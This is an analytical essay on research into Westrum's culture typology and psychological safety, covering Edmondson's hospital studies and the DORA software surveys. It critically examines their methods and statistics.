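A doctor's order passes through secretaries, nurses and pharmacists before the patient gets the drug, and anyone along the way can make a mistake or catch someone else's. Edmondson expected better-led units to have fewer errors. She tested this in eight units picked at random from two urban teaching hospitals, according to *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Psych Safety's summary of her 1996 paper.

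For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts every day, visiting the units and collecting confidential written reports. Edmondson separately sent a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork to 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists, and 159 replied. Another researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, observed the eight units and ranked them by how openly people discussed mistakes.

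Edmondson found higher rates of detected errors in units where staff thought well of their nurse manager, the opposite of what she had expected. The rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 detected errors per thousand patient days. The correlation between a unit's rank for errors and its rank for the manager's coaching was 0.74, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly. She wondered whether the better-led units had sicker patients, but the link became slightly stronger when she allowed for severity of illness.

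She then considered that the number of detected errors depends on both how many errors people make and what share of them is detected. Suppose the units with the highest and lowest rates of detected errors both made 30 errors per thousand patient days. Investigators would count 23.7 in the first if 79 per cent were detected, and 2.3 in the second if about 8 per cent were. They would get the same counts if half the errors were detected in each unit and the first, which was well led, made about ten times as many as the second.

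Some of the evidence favours the first explanation. The independent observer's ranking of the units for openness closely matched their error rates, except for one unit. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, but only 0.31 with errors that also turned up in the charts. If well-led units had made more mistakes, the charts should have shown it too. With eight units, however, the gap between the two correlations could easily be due to chance. Edmondson's direct measure of willingness to report had a correlation of 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. She accepted that her data could not separate actual errors from detected ones, and that it was speculation to say open units made fewer mistakes.

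According to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill*, nurse managers in the authoritarian units tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made a mistake said she was made to feel "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and talked about their own mistakes. A later conference paper, *Work Environment and Error Reporting by Nurses*, also links nurses' error reporting to their manager's behaviour and to how safe they feel.

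Westrum calls Edmondson's study "a most striking confirmation" of his typology, though he grants that her numbers are only suggestive. The study supports one of his main claims, that a manager's treatment of messengers affects what the manager hears. It does not show that there are three types, because Edmondson compared units on a range from authoritarian to open, and nothing in that range separates a pathological unit from a bureaucratic one. It also does not establish whether patients in open units were safer.

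Edmondson and Westrum differ on what to call the pattern. She told Harvard Magazine that it was "not an 'organizational culture' effect" but belonged to small work groups, typically of four to 20 people, and depended on particular doctors and nurse managers. Her account is consistent with Westrum's typology when he applies it to single units. It also means that a hospital's senior managers may not know which units are open, and may mistake those that report the most errors for the worst.

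### Heart surgery and intensive care

Edmondson and two colleagues later studied 16 hospitals that were learning to operate on the heart through a small opening between the ribs. The surgeon sees less this way than in the usual open-chest operation and depends more on what the rest of the team reports, so a nurse or technician who hesitates to interrupt is a bigger problem.

All the hospitals had respected heart surgery departments, but only some teams made the method part of their routine. In Westrum's summary, surgeons on the successful teams chose members carefully, held briefings before operations, encouraged open discussion and reduced status differences. He thinks this strongly supports the generative model over the bureaucratic one.

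The result fits the last row of Westrum's table, on novelty, better than his claims about safety. The researchers compared how well teams adopted a technique, and did not show that open teams had fewer patient deaths. Surgeons who were keen on the new method may also have prepared their teams better and persisted longer, so openness may explain only part of their success.

Intensive care units allow a stricter test, because researchers can count deaths and adjust for how ill the patients were. Westrum reports that a promising 1986 study suggested that cooperation among staff lowered mortality, but that a follow-up did not support it. He comments that if culture makes a difference, "it should not be so hard to detect".

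He was probably referring to *The performance of intensive care units* (1994), which covers 17,440 patients in 42 units. The researchers combined culture, leadership, coordination, communication and the handling of conflict into one measure of how staff interacted. Each figure below is a standardized coefficient, the number of standard deviations an outcome is expected to change when this measure rises by one standard deviation.

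| Outcome | Size of the link with better staff interaction |
|---|---|
| Higher rated technical quality of care | 0.81 |
| Higher rated ability to meet families' needs | 0.74 |
| Lower nurse turnover | 0.36 |
| Shorter stays, adjusted for risk | 0.34 |
| Lower mortality, adjusted for risk | No significant link reported |

The link was strongest for outcomes that people rated, about half as strong for those that administrators could count, and absent from the findings on deaths. Mortality was associated with the technology a unit had and the range of illnesses it treated. One explanation is that people who get on well rate each other highly. Another is that teamwork does save lives, but too few for a comparison of 42 units to detect. Rothschild similarly writes in *"Closed" Intensive Care Units and Other Models of Care*, a review of the evidence on intensive care, that most features of how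 these units are organized have no demonstrable effect. Westrum's comment is therefore a little too critical of his own theory, but the study does not support the theory on mortality, the outcome that matters most to patients.

### Westrum's types in hospital surveys

Unlike these researchers, Parker and colleagues set out to use Westrum's typology. They first expanded its three types to five levels for the oil industry, in the same line of research as Hudson's ladder, and then adapted it for British health care as the Manchester Patient Safety Framework. The levels have the same names as Hudson's, except that the middle one is called bureaucratic instead of calculative.

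Law, Zimmerman and colleagues (2010), in *Assessment of Safety Culture Maturity in a Hospital Setting*, tried a questionnaire based on this framework in four programmes at Hamilton Health Sciences, a Canadian hospital group. In most safety surveys, people rate how far they agree with a statement, but here they chose the best fit from five descriptions in jumbled order. For the flow of information, one option describes teams so secretive that members do not share information even with each other, another describes official sharing mechanisms that people do not use effectively, and the most open describes teams that share information with other organizations, even abroad.

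Of 360 staff, 163 replied. For each of ten aspects of safety, Law and colleagues gave the hospital the highest level that at least 66 per cent of respondents had chosen or exceeded. The hospital was rated proactive on three aspects, including teamwork, bureaucratic on six, and reactive on the management of personnel. These ratings are sensitive to small changes in the replies. The recording of incidents missed the proactive level by 0.16 of a percentage point, so one more favourable reply would have moved it up. Nurses made up 63 per cent of the sample and physicians 2.5 per cent.

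Hospital staff in the pilot were able to place their workplace on a version of the typology. The researchers did not compare these placements with errors or harm to patients, so the pilot provides no evidence that the placements predict anything.

A survey of intensive care staff in 40 hospitals run by the Hospital Corporation of America used the two-axis typology that separates "group" cultures from "developmental" ones. Where staff described a group culture, with teamwork and participation, they also reported better attitudes to safety, with correlations mostly between 0.44 and 0.55, and where they described a hierarchy, they reported worse attitudes. The same 1,406 people answered both sets of questions, so a nurse who was unhappy at work could have lowered both scores. Physicians also described the culture more favorably than nurses did, so a hospital's apparent culture depends partly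 on which staff respond.

This survey seems to contradict Edmondson's finding of large differences between units. Differences between intensive care units in the same hospital accounted for only 2.7 per cent of the variation in answers. But that percentage is a share of all the variation, including disagreements between individuals. Most of the hospitals also contributed only one or two units of the same kind, whereas Edmondson's units did different kinds of work under very different managers.

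### Psychological safety in 51 work teams

Edmondson (1999) made the lesson of the hospital study measurable in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*. She defines psychological safety as a shared belief "that the team is safe for interpersonal risk taking". The risk is of looking ignorant, incompetent or disruptive in front of colleagues. She distinguishes this belief from cohesiveness, because members of a close-knit group may be reluctant to disagree. A psychologically safe team also need not be permissive or always cheerful.

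She tested the idea at an office furniture manufacturer with about 5,000 employees. After watching meetings and interviewing staff, she surveyed 53 teams, ranging from chair makers to managers, and 427 members of 51 teams responded. They rated statements such as "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you". They also reported how often their team sought feedback, looked for better ways to work and did other things she calls learning behaviour. For each team, she asked two or three managers who received its work to rate its learning and performance.

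Members of a team tended to agree about how safe it was and to differ from other teams in the same company, so it made sense to treat safety as a property of the team. Safer teams also learned more. Psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the differences in learning behaviour when members rated their own team's learning, and 35 per cent when outsiders rated it. The gap suggests how much a link can be inflated when the same people rate both things, but even the lower figure is substantial.

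The link with performance was less direct. Outsiders gave better ratings to teams with more psychological safety, but when Edmondson added learning behaviour to the analysis, the separate contribution of safety fell from 0.67 to 0.25 and was no longer significant. This is consistent with safety helping a team only by encouraging learning behaviour, such as asking a customer for an opinion early enough to change the design. Edmondson had also expected confidence in the team's ability to matter, but it added little once she controlled for safety.

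She followed up seven of the teams that had learned the most or the least. Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, which summarizes her study, describes a team that stained wooden parts. When someone pointed out drips, its members used to look for a fault to hold against that person, but they had come to thank the person instead. The team learned well even though the company kept taking its members away for other jobs. One publications team scored 3.9 for psychological safety, while two others with the same design and resources scored 5.0 and 5.9. A member of the lowest-scoring team said its leader did not want to know when things went badly.

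Edmondson cautions that because she surveyed one company at one time, her data cannot show whether psychological safety produces learning or successful learning makes people feel safe. She also could not fully separate psychological safety from trust. Westrum would expect a leader's behaviour to create psychological safety. Edmondson's results are consistent with that, but the effect of leaders' coaching fell just short of statistical significance when she accounted for the team's resources and information.

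Google did much to popularize the idea of psychological safety. In Project Aristotle, a study of about 180 Google teams, the company's researchers ranked it first among five features of effective teams. Google described the results on its website instead of in a scientific journal, so outsiders can't easily judge how strong the link was. The study supports the idea's relevance to software companies, but adds little to the evidence that psychological safety makes teams more effective.

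By then there were enough studies for a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. Frazier and colleagues published one online in 2016, and a reading list from UC San Diego describes it as a comprehensive analysis of what produces psychological safety and how it affects task performance. Pooling reduces the influence of chance, but not of a bias that most of the studies share. If most of them had asked the same people about both safety and performance, their average result would still exaggerate the link, as the 63 per cent figure did in Edmondson's study.

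### Are patients safer?

Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological safety and patient safety*, left out studies that relied on staff ratings of patient safety, to avoid bias. They screened 573 titles and kept nine studies with objective measures. Eight came from the United States, and 88 per cent of the roughly 18,000 participants were nurses. Five of the nine found a significant link between psychological safety and patient safety, but the reviewers said they could not draw a clear conclusion.

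One reason is that the studies disagree about what counts as a good result. Edmondson treats more reported errors as a sign of openness. Two studies in the review, by Leroy and colleagues in 2012 and Brimhall and colleagues in 2023, found fewer reported errors where psychological safety was higher. Vogus and Sutcliffe, in *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, also treat fewer reported medication errors as the better outcome. All of them may be right about the hospitals they studied, since staff who speak up could report a larger share of their errors while making fewer. But the number of reports cannot test the value of psychological safety if both more and fewer reports can count in its favour.

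Outcomes that do not depend on reporting are more informative, but the results for them have so far been less encouraging. Arnetz and colleagues surveyed 432 hospital nurses and, according to the review's main text, found no significant link between a unit's psychological safety and bloodstream infections, urinary infections or ventilator complications, although the review's abstract lists ventilator complications among the significant results. In a study of psychiatric units, those with higher psychological safety restrained patients less often but secluded them more often, so it is hard to say which units did better. When Ridley and colleagues followed a training programme for heart and chest surgery teams, errors tended to fall although psychological safety did not measurably change.

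Hospitals can also find errors without waiting for anyone to report them. Kim Adcock, the head of radiology at Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, used years of patient records to work out how many tumours each doctor had missed when reading mammograms. Even experts miss 10 to 15 per cent, so one missed tumour reveals little about a doctor, but the long-run figures showed who fell outside the normal range. Adcock gave each doctor their results and let them re-examine the X-rays they had misread. If researchers had figures like these for many teams, they could check whether psychologically safe teams make fewer mistakes.

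### When more safety does not help

Psychological safety may also have drawbacks. Montgomery and colleagues cite research on nurses by Eldor and colleagues, who found that very high levels could harm performance on routine tasks, perhaps because people became distracted or began to experiment. Edmondson had similarly noted in 1999 that learning behaviour takes time and might make teams with highly repetitive work less efficient.

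The suggested harm comes from distraction and experiments, and the finding does not imply that nurses on routine tasks report too many faults. It therefore gives managers no reason to make nurses a little afraid. A hospital could invite nurses to question a procedure at a meeting and expect them to follow it on the ward. The finding is a bigger problem for Westrum's table, which lists welcoming messengers and welcoming novelty together as generative traits. For routine work, welcoming messengers may be valuable at any level, while welcoming novelty has a limit.

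Feeling safe does not guarantee that people will use an official reporting system. Montgomery and colleagues describe a cancer radiotherapy department where physicians felt the safest of all the professions but were less likely to use the system than colleagues who felt less safe. The physicians may have been confident enough to raise problems in person, or may have thought that filling in forms was someone else's job. In another part of this research, psychological safety did predict willingness to report, but its effect on reports of near misses was strongest when the event had come close to causing harm. The effect was weaker for events further from harm, and many of the anomalies that concern Westrum appear at that earlier stage.

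### How psychological safety differs from information flow

Psychological safety is a belief team members hold about how the others will react, while information flow, in Westrum's sense, is a pattern of behaviour across an organization. The two overlap most in the table rows where Westrum covers messengers and failure. Psychological safety does not cover whether departments cooperate, whether anyone passes a report on, or whether its recipient has the authority to act.

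Two hypothetical bus depots illustrate the difference. Drivers at each depot notice 100 faults a year. At the first, drivers trust one another and their supervisor and report 90 of the faults, but head office acts on only a fifth of the reports. At the second, the company runs an excellent fault-reporting line and mechanics repair nine in ten reported faults, but drivers fear blame and report only 20. Each depot makes 18 repairs a year.

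#### A safe team whose reports go nowhere

The first depot would score highly on a survey of psychological safety. But if its drivers reported the remaining ten faults, only two more repairs would follow, whereas 18 more would follow if head office acted on twice as many reports. In Westrum's typology, the team may be generative, but the company neglects its messengers as a bureaucratic organization does.

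Anita Tucker and Edmondson found a similar weakness in nine hospitals selected for their efforts to improve quality. Nurses there ran into nearly one problem an hour, such as missing supplies or information, and spent 15 per cent of their time dealing with them. In 93 per cent of cases they found a quick way round the problem, sometimes by taking supplies from the next unit. They did something about the cause in only 7 per cent of cases, even counting any mention of the problem to someone remotely able to help. Fear is an unlikely explanation, since reporting an empty cupboard is much less embarrassing than admitting a mistake. The nurses had little time, and as professionals they were expected to cope without bothering busy colleagues.

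Bahadurzada, Kerrissey and Edmondson (2024), in *Speaking Up and Taking Action*, studied what has to happen after someone speaks up. They used surveys from 2019 and 2021 of 14,943 patient-care staff in a large American health system. Besides psychological safety, they measured whether people saw problems as shared and involved whoever was needed to solve them. Staff who felt psychologically safer saw more improvement in patient safety, and this link was stronger where people solved problems jointly. This fits the depot arithmetic, because an extra report is worth more when someone is likely to act on it.

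The study again measured improvement by staff opinion, for instance on whether mistakes had led to positive changes. It also included only people who answered both surveys, so it missed anyone who had resigned in frustration between 2019 and 2021. Bahadurzada and colleagues warn that staff who feel ignored may stop speaking up. If so, the first depot's drivers would file fewer than their current 90 reports, and within a few years an observer might see their silence and wrongly conclude that they had always been afraid.

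#### Good channels that people fear to use

At the second depot, doubling the number of fault reports would lead to 18 more repairs, while fixing every fault already reported would add only two. An auditor who checked only procedures would still prefer this depot because its fault line is well staffed.

In Edmondson's study of eight hospital units, investigators offered all staff the same confidential way to report drug errors, but the number of errors that came to light only through voluntary reports still rose and fell with the nurse manager's coaching. Confidentiality did not make up for a manager who, as one nurse put it, made her feel "on trial". A confidential form can hide a name from outsiders, but colleagues on a small unit may well guess who was on duty.

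By Westrum's standards, information flows poorly in the second depot despite its procedures, because it stays with the drivers. Fear of blame would suggest the pathological type, but low use of the fault-reporting line does not prove that the drivers are afraid, since the physicians in the radiotherapy department felt safe and also made little use of theirs. To find out, an outsider would have to ask the drivers what they had noticed but not reported, and what they thought would happen if they reported it.

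## The DORA surveys of software organizations

Hospital researchers tried Westrum's typology on a few hundred people at a time, but more than 36,000 professionals had taken part in DORA's software research over nearly a decade, according to its *Accelerate State of DevOps Report 2023* (2023). DevOps is a movement to get the developers who write software and the operations staff who run it to work together. In many companies the two groups were in separate departments and blamed each other when something broke, so Westrum's ideas about bridging and scapegoats had an obvious appeal.

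### Six statements and an average

DORA's guide to generative culture lists six statements for measuring it. Respondents rate each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), with 4 meaning neither agree nor disagree, and researchers average the six ratings. DORA advises showing the statements together without a title, presumably so that respondents do not guess which answers the researchers want.

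The table gives the six statements, with scores for two imaginary teams that write software for a bus company.

| Statement | Timetable team | Ticketing team |
|---|---|---|
| Information is actively sought | 5 | 6 |
| Messengers are not punished when they deliver news of failures or other bad news | 5 | 2 |
| Responsibilities are shared | 5 | 6 |
| Cross-functional collaboration is encouraged and rewarded | 5 | 7 |
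| Failures are treated primarily as opportunities to improve the system | 5 | 3 |
| New ideas are welcomed | 5 | 6 |
| **Average** | **5** | **5** |

Both teams average 5, so a manager who sees only the averages would not know how they differ. A programmer who finds a serious fault can probably report it safely on the timetable team but has good reason to keep quiet on the ticketing team.

The statements cover most of Westrum's table but not its first row, on whether an organization cares most about power, rules or performance. They also describe only the generative column, so disagreement doesn't show which of the other two types an organization resembles. Someone may disagree that responsibilities are shared because people shirk them, as in a pathological organization, or because everyone keeps to a narrow job, as in a bureaucratic one.

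Bureaucratic organizations neglect messengers without punishing them, so even an employee whose reports nobody reads could honestly give the statement about messengers a 7. Rodney Rocha, the NASA engineer who never sent his e-mail about Columbia, might have agreed with it too, since nobody seems to have threatened him.

DORA has changed the wording over time. *What We Learned from Four Years of Sciencing the Crap Out of DevOps* (Forsgren, 2016) lists an earlier version in which one statement combined the ideas that failures are learning opportunities and that their messengers are not punished. A respondent who agreed with only one of these had no good answer. The present version separates them, so scores from different years are not based on quite the same questions.

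### What "valid and reliable" means

DORA calls the six statements "highly valid and reliable statistically". "Valid" and "reliable" have narrower meanings in survey research than in ordinary speech. Culture is a construct, meaning that researchers cannot observe it directly, so they measure it through several questions. They then check whether the answers follow the pattern they would expect if the questions all measured the same thing.

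Forsgren names three such checks. Convergent validity means answers to statements about the same construct rise and fall together. Discriminant validity means those answers are less closely related to answers about something else. If the six culture statements correlated as strongly with "I am glad I chose to work for this organization" as with one another, they might only be measuring whether people like their employer. Reliability means the answers are consistent enough for their average to contain more signal than noise.

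The usual measure of reliability is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* statements, the formula is:

α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the statements' variances / variance of the total score)

Variance measures how widely the answers are spread. Suppose each of the six statements has a variance of 2. If the answers are uncorrelated, the variance of the total is 6 × 2 = 12, and alpha is 0. If every pair of statements has a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the total is 42, so alpha is 6/5 × (1 − 12/42), or about 0.86. Researchers commonly want an alpha of at least 0.7.

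A high alpha does not prove that the statements measure only one thing. Suppose three statements about bad news correlate at 0.8 with one another, three about teamwork do the same, and each statement correlates at only 0.3 with those in the other set. The average correlation across all 15 pairs is 0.5, and alpha is still 0.86. Researchers therefore also use factor analysis, which identifies groups of answers that move together.

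Survey answers can change what researchers think they have measured. Forsgren and her colleagues wrote five statements about how a company learns of failures, intending them to form a single construct. The answers fell into two groups, one for hearing about failures from customers or a network operations centre and the other for hearing about them from the company's own monitoring systems. The researchers then treated these as separate constructs.

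None of these checks shows that respondents describe their culture correctly. If everyone rated every statement two points too high, and nobody reached the top of the scale, the correlations and alpha would stay the same. An outsider would have to observe the culture directly, as the independent observer did in Edmondson's study of eight hospital units. DORA also checks whether a construct relates to other constructs as expected, which it calls external validity, but in its surveys the other constructs come from the same questionnaire.

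DORA cites its use of Westrum's typology as an example of reusing "previously validated measures". This description is generous, because Westrum published a table in 2004 and left open whether surveys can measure culture. The software researchers wrote the survey statements themselves, so the validation comes mainly from their own surveys.

### How one average becomes three types

The guide says how to calculate the average but not which averages count as pathological, bureaucratic or generative. In the culture chapter of the 2023 report, DORA compares teams with and without generative cultures, again without giving the score that separates them. Anyone publishing the share of organizations in each type has to choose cut-offs, and the choice greatly affects the shares.

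For its 2023 results, DORA converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 10. The mean score for Westrum's culture was 7.3 and the median was 7.8. A quarter of respondents scored below 6.1 and a quarter above 8.6. The mean corresponds to about 5.4 on the original seven-point scale, so the typical respondent mildly agreed with the statements.

| Way of choosing the cut-offs | Share of respondents counted as generative |
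|---|---|
| Divide the scale into equal thirds, at 3.3 and 6.7 | More than half |
| Divide the respondents into three equal groups | One third |
| Count only those at least one standard deviation above the mean | About one sixth, if the scores follow a bell curve |

DORA used the last method for a different purpose in 2022, to define high and low levels of security practices. Dividing respondents into three equal groups would put a third of them in the pathological category even if they all worked somewhere pleasant. A statement such as "a third of software organizations are generative" therefore means almost nothing unless the cut-offs are given.

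A score in the middle of the scale is also weak evidence of bureaucracy. A respondent who averages 4 has neither agreed nor disagreed overall with six statements about a generative culture. None of the statements mentions rules or departmental territory, so the score measures how generative an organization seems, and "bureaucratic" is just a label for a moderate score.

### My team or my organization

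Most of the statements in the guide begin "On my team". In DORA's *Survey Questions*, the list behind its core model, all six follow the words "In my organization", as they do in *Survey Questions* (2023). The guide warns against more than minor changes because they could affect the statistical properties, but with this one, people describe their organization instead of their team.

The change matters if, as Peryer finds, people judge their own team most favourably. Suppose a company has ten teams, and everyone would give their own team a 6 and the other nine a 4. If researchers ask about "my team", the company averages 6. If they ask about "my organization", it averages slightly more than 4. On DORA's scale from 0 to 10, the same company, with no change in behaviour, would score 8.3 with the first wording and roughly 5 with the second.

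DORA does not always distinguish teams from organizations. In 2023 it asked about organizations but reported a result about "teams with generative cultures". It also recruits individuals rather than whole teams, through blog posts, e-mail, social media and paid panels, so the score for a team or company is usually one person's opinion. Unlike Edmondson, who surveyed several members of each team, DORA mostly cannot tell whether a respondent's colleagues would agree. Nearly a quarter of the respondents in 2023 were managers or top executives, who may not hear what their staff hear.

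DORA may be dropping the six statements from its annual survey. Its *Survey Questions* (2025) no longer has the "Culture" heading they used to appear under. It has five other questions under "Learning culture", on whether the team has clear goals, how often it analyses its performance, whether a poor result would change its plans, whether its measurements reflect its actual performance, and whether it encourages curiosity and questions. A team could do well on all of these and still punish people who bring bad news. DORA's core list still includes the six statements.

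DORA has meanwhile turned to other subjects. Its 2024 report has a chapter on "transformational leadership", with an estimated 9.9 per cent reduction in burnout, according to the published list of corrections (DORA, 2024). DORA's website lists more recent titles, including one on the state of AI-assisted software development and another on the return on investment from it.

### From job satisfaction to security

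The *2014 State of DevOps Report* was the first in the series to include Westrum's typology. Puppet Labs, a software company, produced it with the publisher IT Revolution Press and the consultancy ThoughtWorks, using more than 9,200 responses from 110 countries. They introduced Westrum as a sociologist who had found that culture predicted safety in health care, though Westrum's own account of the evidence is much more tentative.

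The researchers reported that a high-trust culture was one of the five best predictors of IT performance and also predicted the whole organization's profitability, market share and productivity. In the 2014 result, IT performance meant how often a team released new software, how quickly a change reached users, and how fast the team recovered from a failure. The researchers had meant to include the share of changes that fail, which is the measure closest to safety, but dropped it because it was not significantly correlated with the other measures.

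The best predictor of organizational performance was job satisfaction. The website Continuous Delivery presents this as a chain, in which good information flow is the biggest predictor of job satisfaction, which in turn is the biggest predictor of profitability, market share and productivity. But Puppet Labs listed culture and job satisfaction as each other's top predictor, and the survey gives no reason to prefer one direction to the other.

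Later surveys added more outcomes. DORA says its 2019 analysis showed that psychological safety predicted software delivery, organizational performance and productivity. In DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps 2021*, inclusive teams with a generative culture reported less burnout during the COVID-19 pandemic.

#### Security practices in 2022

Culture was the biggest predictor of security practices in DORA's *2022 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*. Organizations with high trust and little blame were 1.6 times as likely as those with low trust and much blame to make above-average use of new security practices. These practices came from SLSA, a framework for preventing attackers from tampering with software while a company is building it. One requires two trusted people to approve every change. DORA suggests that engineers in a generative culture see less risk in reporting a possible security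 problem, which is what Westrum would expect.

However, the result did not hold for a second set of practices, the Secure Software Development Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. DORA had expected answers about the two sets to overlap, but respondents from generative cultures were no more likely than others to report following this framework. In a footnote, DORA suggests that the format of the questions may explain the difference. It had asked how firmly established the SLSA practices were, but had asked people to agree or disagree with statements about the other framework, and early tests had shown that people tended to agree with some security questions regardless of the facts.

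This explanation is open to question because the six culture statements also ask people to agree or disagree. A habit of agreeing with everything should therefore have made the link between culture and the second framework look stronger. It could have hidden the link only if so many people agreed with the security statements that their answers hardly varied. The cautious reading is that generative cultures were associated with one measure of security but not another.

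In an online summary of the same research, DORA (2022) also uses the figure of 1.6 for a different comparison, between the organizational performance of teams with high and low levels of security practices. Both comparisons may be correct, but someone quoting "1.6 times" should check which one they mean.

#### Fast teams that were not generative

The 2022 report also contains results that don't fit the general claim about culture well. DORA sorted respondents into four groups by how fast, stable and reliable their software was.

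| Group | Share of respondents | Software | Culture and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowing | 17% | Fast, stable and reliable | Tended to disregard generative principles; second-best organizational performance |
| Slowing | 34% | Stable and reliable, with infrequent releases | Generative |
| Starting | 28% | Neither good nor bad on any measure | Possibly at an early stage of development |
| Retiring | 21% | Reliable, but slow and unstable | Best organizational performance; most burnout |

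People in the group with the best software tended to disregard the principles of a generative culture. About half of all changes caused a failure in the group with the best organizational performance, and recovery could take months. DORA called these results surprising and thought chance was a highly possible explanation. It also noted that the Flowing group tended to come from smaller companies, and that larger companies report better organizational performance for reasons that may have little to do with technology. That explanation may well be right, but it also means that a company's size can outweigh whatever culture contributes.

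#### Thirty per cent in 2023

The best-known figure is from the 2023 report, in which DORA found that teams with generative cultures had 30 per cent higher organizational performance than teams without. It also found substantial improvements in software delivery, job satisfaction and productivity, and substantially less burnout. DORA (2023) has published two lists of corrections, neither of which changes the 30 per cent figure. DORA writes in the report that a generative culture "drives" higher performance, but in a summary on its website DORA (2023) says only that generative cultures "correlate with" it.

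The 30 per cent higher performance is a difference in survey scores, not in profit. Respondents rated how well their organization had met its goals over the past year for profitability, customer satisfaction, market share and similar measures, and DORA converted their answers to a score from 0 to 10. The percentage depends partly on where the scale starts. If teams without a generative culture averaged 5.5, for example, teams with one would average 7.15. On a scale from 1 to 7, the same answers would give 4.3 and 5.29, a difference of 23 per cent.

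The 2023 survey also included a measure arguably closer to Westrum's idea of information flow. DORA asked whether people kept answering the same questions, whether "knowledge silos" stopped them from getting ideas across the organization, and whether waiting for answers disrupted their work. These questions concern particular experiences, so a flattering general impression of the organization is less likely to affect the answers than it is for "information is actively sought". Where knowledge sharing was better, software delivery and reliability were substantially better too, but organizational performance was slightly worse. If information flow is what makes generative organizations succeed, this measure should have been associated with every outcome in the same direction as the six statements were.

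### What "predicts" means in these reports

DORA estimated most of its earlier results with a path model. The researchers first draw a diagram with a box for each construct and an arrow for each effect they expect. They turn each respondent's answers into one score per box. They then estimate the strength of each arrow, usually as the expected difference, in standard deviations, in the score at its head when the score at its tail differs by one standard deviation.

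The strength of an indirect link is the product of the strengths of the arrows along it. If the arrow from culture to software delivery had a strength of 0.4 and the one from software delivery to organizational performance had a strength of 0.3, the indirect link from culture to organizational performance would have a strength of 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Any direct arrow from culture to organizational performance would add to that.

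DORA (2022) says it used a version called partial least squares, which aims to predict the outcome as well as possible and does not test how well the whole diagram fits the data. DORA (2019) describes the same method for that year's survey. In both years DORA showed only arrows that passed the usual test of statistical significance, meaning that a link at least that strong would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if there were no real link.

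This procedure doesn't show which way an arrow should point. With only two boxes, the strength of the arrow is their correlation, which is the same in both directions. Sharing information may help a company make more money, but a company that makes more money may also find it easier to forgive mistakes, pay for experiments and keep its departments from fighting over the budget.

Forsgren says that the researchers tested for prediction only if a study followed people over time, was a randomized experiment, or had a design based on theory. The surveys did not follow people over time and were not experiments, so they relied on theory. The claim that culture "predicts" performance therefore means that the two scores are related in the survey and that, according to an existing theory, culture affects performance. It does not mean that anyone measured culture in one year and performance in the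 next. The theory about culture was largely Westrum's, so the result cannot confirm that he was right about culture affecting performance rather than the reverse.

In 2023 DORA replaced its single large model with several smaller ones and used diagrams to work out which other factors it had to allow for. To show that two things can be correlated without one causing the other, it cites American figures for mozzarella consumption and doctorates in civil engineering, which have a correlation of 0.96 because both rose over the same ten years. DORA can allow only for factors it asked about, and it describes its data as "not experimental". It also says that culture and practices give rise to each other, which is hard to reconcile with causal arrows that point only one way.

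### How mood can link unrelated answers

As in some of the hospital surveys, the same person rates both the culture and the results, so a good or bad mood can raise or lower both ratings. This alone can produce a strong correlation between the two.

Suppose that culture and performance are unrelated. Of 200 respondents, half work in organizations that deserve a 6 for culture and half in organizations that deserve a 4. Performance also deserves either a 6 or a 4, and each of the four combinations applies to 50 people. In each group of 50, half are in a good mood and add one point to both ratings, while the rest are in a bad mood and subtract one point from both.

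| Culture rating | Number of people | Their mood | Average rating for performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 50 | All good | 6 |
| 5 | 100 | Half good, half bad | 5 |
| 3 | 50 | All bad | 4 |

A researcher would find that people in the most generative cultures report 50 per cent higher performance than people in the least generative ones. The correlation between the two ratings would be 0.5, which would easily be statistically significant with 200 respondents. Surveying 20,000 people would only make the researcher more confident. Using six statements about culture instead of one would not help either, because a good mood raises all six ratings together. This also raises Cronbach's alpha, so the measure looks more reliable.

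The example exaggerates a real problem. Moods rarely account for half of the variation in people's answers, but in Edmondson's study of work teams, the link between psychological safety and learning was much weaker when outsiders rated the learning. Forsgren says that she and her colleagues test for this kind of bias, which researchers call common method variance. Such a test can rule out a single attitude that dominates all the answers, but it could miss a weaker influence that still accounts for part of a 30 per cent difference.

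DORA could reduce the problem by surveying several people at each company, asking some about culture and others about results. One person's mood could then no longer affect both scores, but company-wide news, such as a record profit or layoffs, still could.

### Objections, replies and commercial interests

Many engineers would rather trust a computer's record of when software changed and failed than people's memories. Forsgren began her 2016 talk by asking who in the audience thought surveys were worthless and who loved the data from their log files. In an article on TechBeacon, the researchers explain that they use surveys because they want data from thousands of companies and could not get access to all their systems. They add that databases do not record culture. A high resignation rate might indicate a bad culture, but people also leave for other reasons, such as a spouse finding a job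 in another state.

This is a good defence of using surveys to measure culture, but a weaker one of using them to measure results, because listed companies publish their profits. About 1,000 respondents to the 2014 survey named their employers, which included 355 listed companies. According to Puppet Labs, the market value of those with high-performing IT grew 50 per cent more over three years than that of those with low-performing IT. The comparison concerned IT performance, not culture, and the researchers called it preliminary. They also reported that the 355 companies had outperformed the S&P 500, which suggests that people were readier to name an employer that was doing well. Still, the researchers could check at least one result against something other than respondents' opinions.

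Another objection is that the respondents chose themselves. People who read DevOps blogs and answer surveys about DevOps may already believe in blameless reviews and expect them to work. Puppet Labs conceded that its sample was not truly random, but thought it large and varied enough for the findings to apply to the whole profession. DORA's *Accelerate* (2019) gave a margin of error of 3 per cent for almost 1,000 respondents. That figure is right for a random sample of 1,000 of the world's software professionals, but it does not account for differences between people who answer such surveys and people who don't.

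The make-up of the sample can greatly affect the results. The share of respondents with at least 16 years' experience fell from 40 per cent in 2021 to 13 per cent in 2022. Frequently merging work into a shared version of the code had been associated with better software delivery in every survey since 2014, but in 2022 it was associated with worse delivery. DORA found that the practice still helped experienced people but not beginners. The finding about culture held despite the change in the sample, which counts in its favour.

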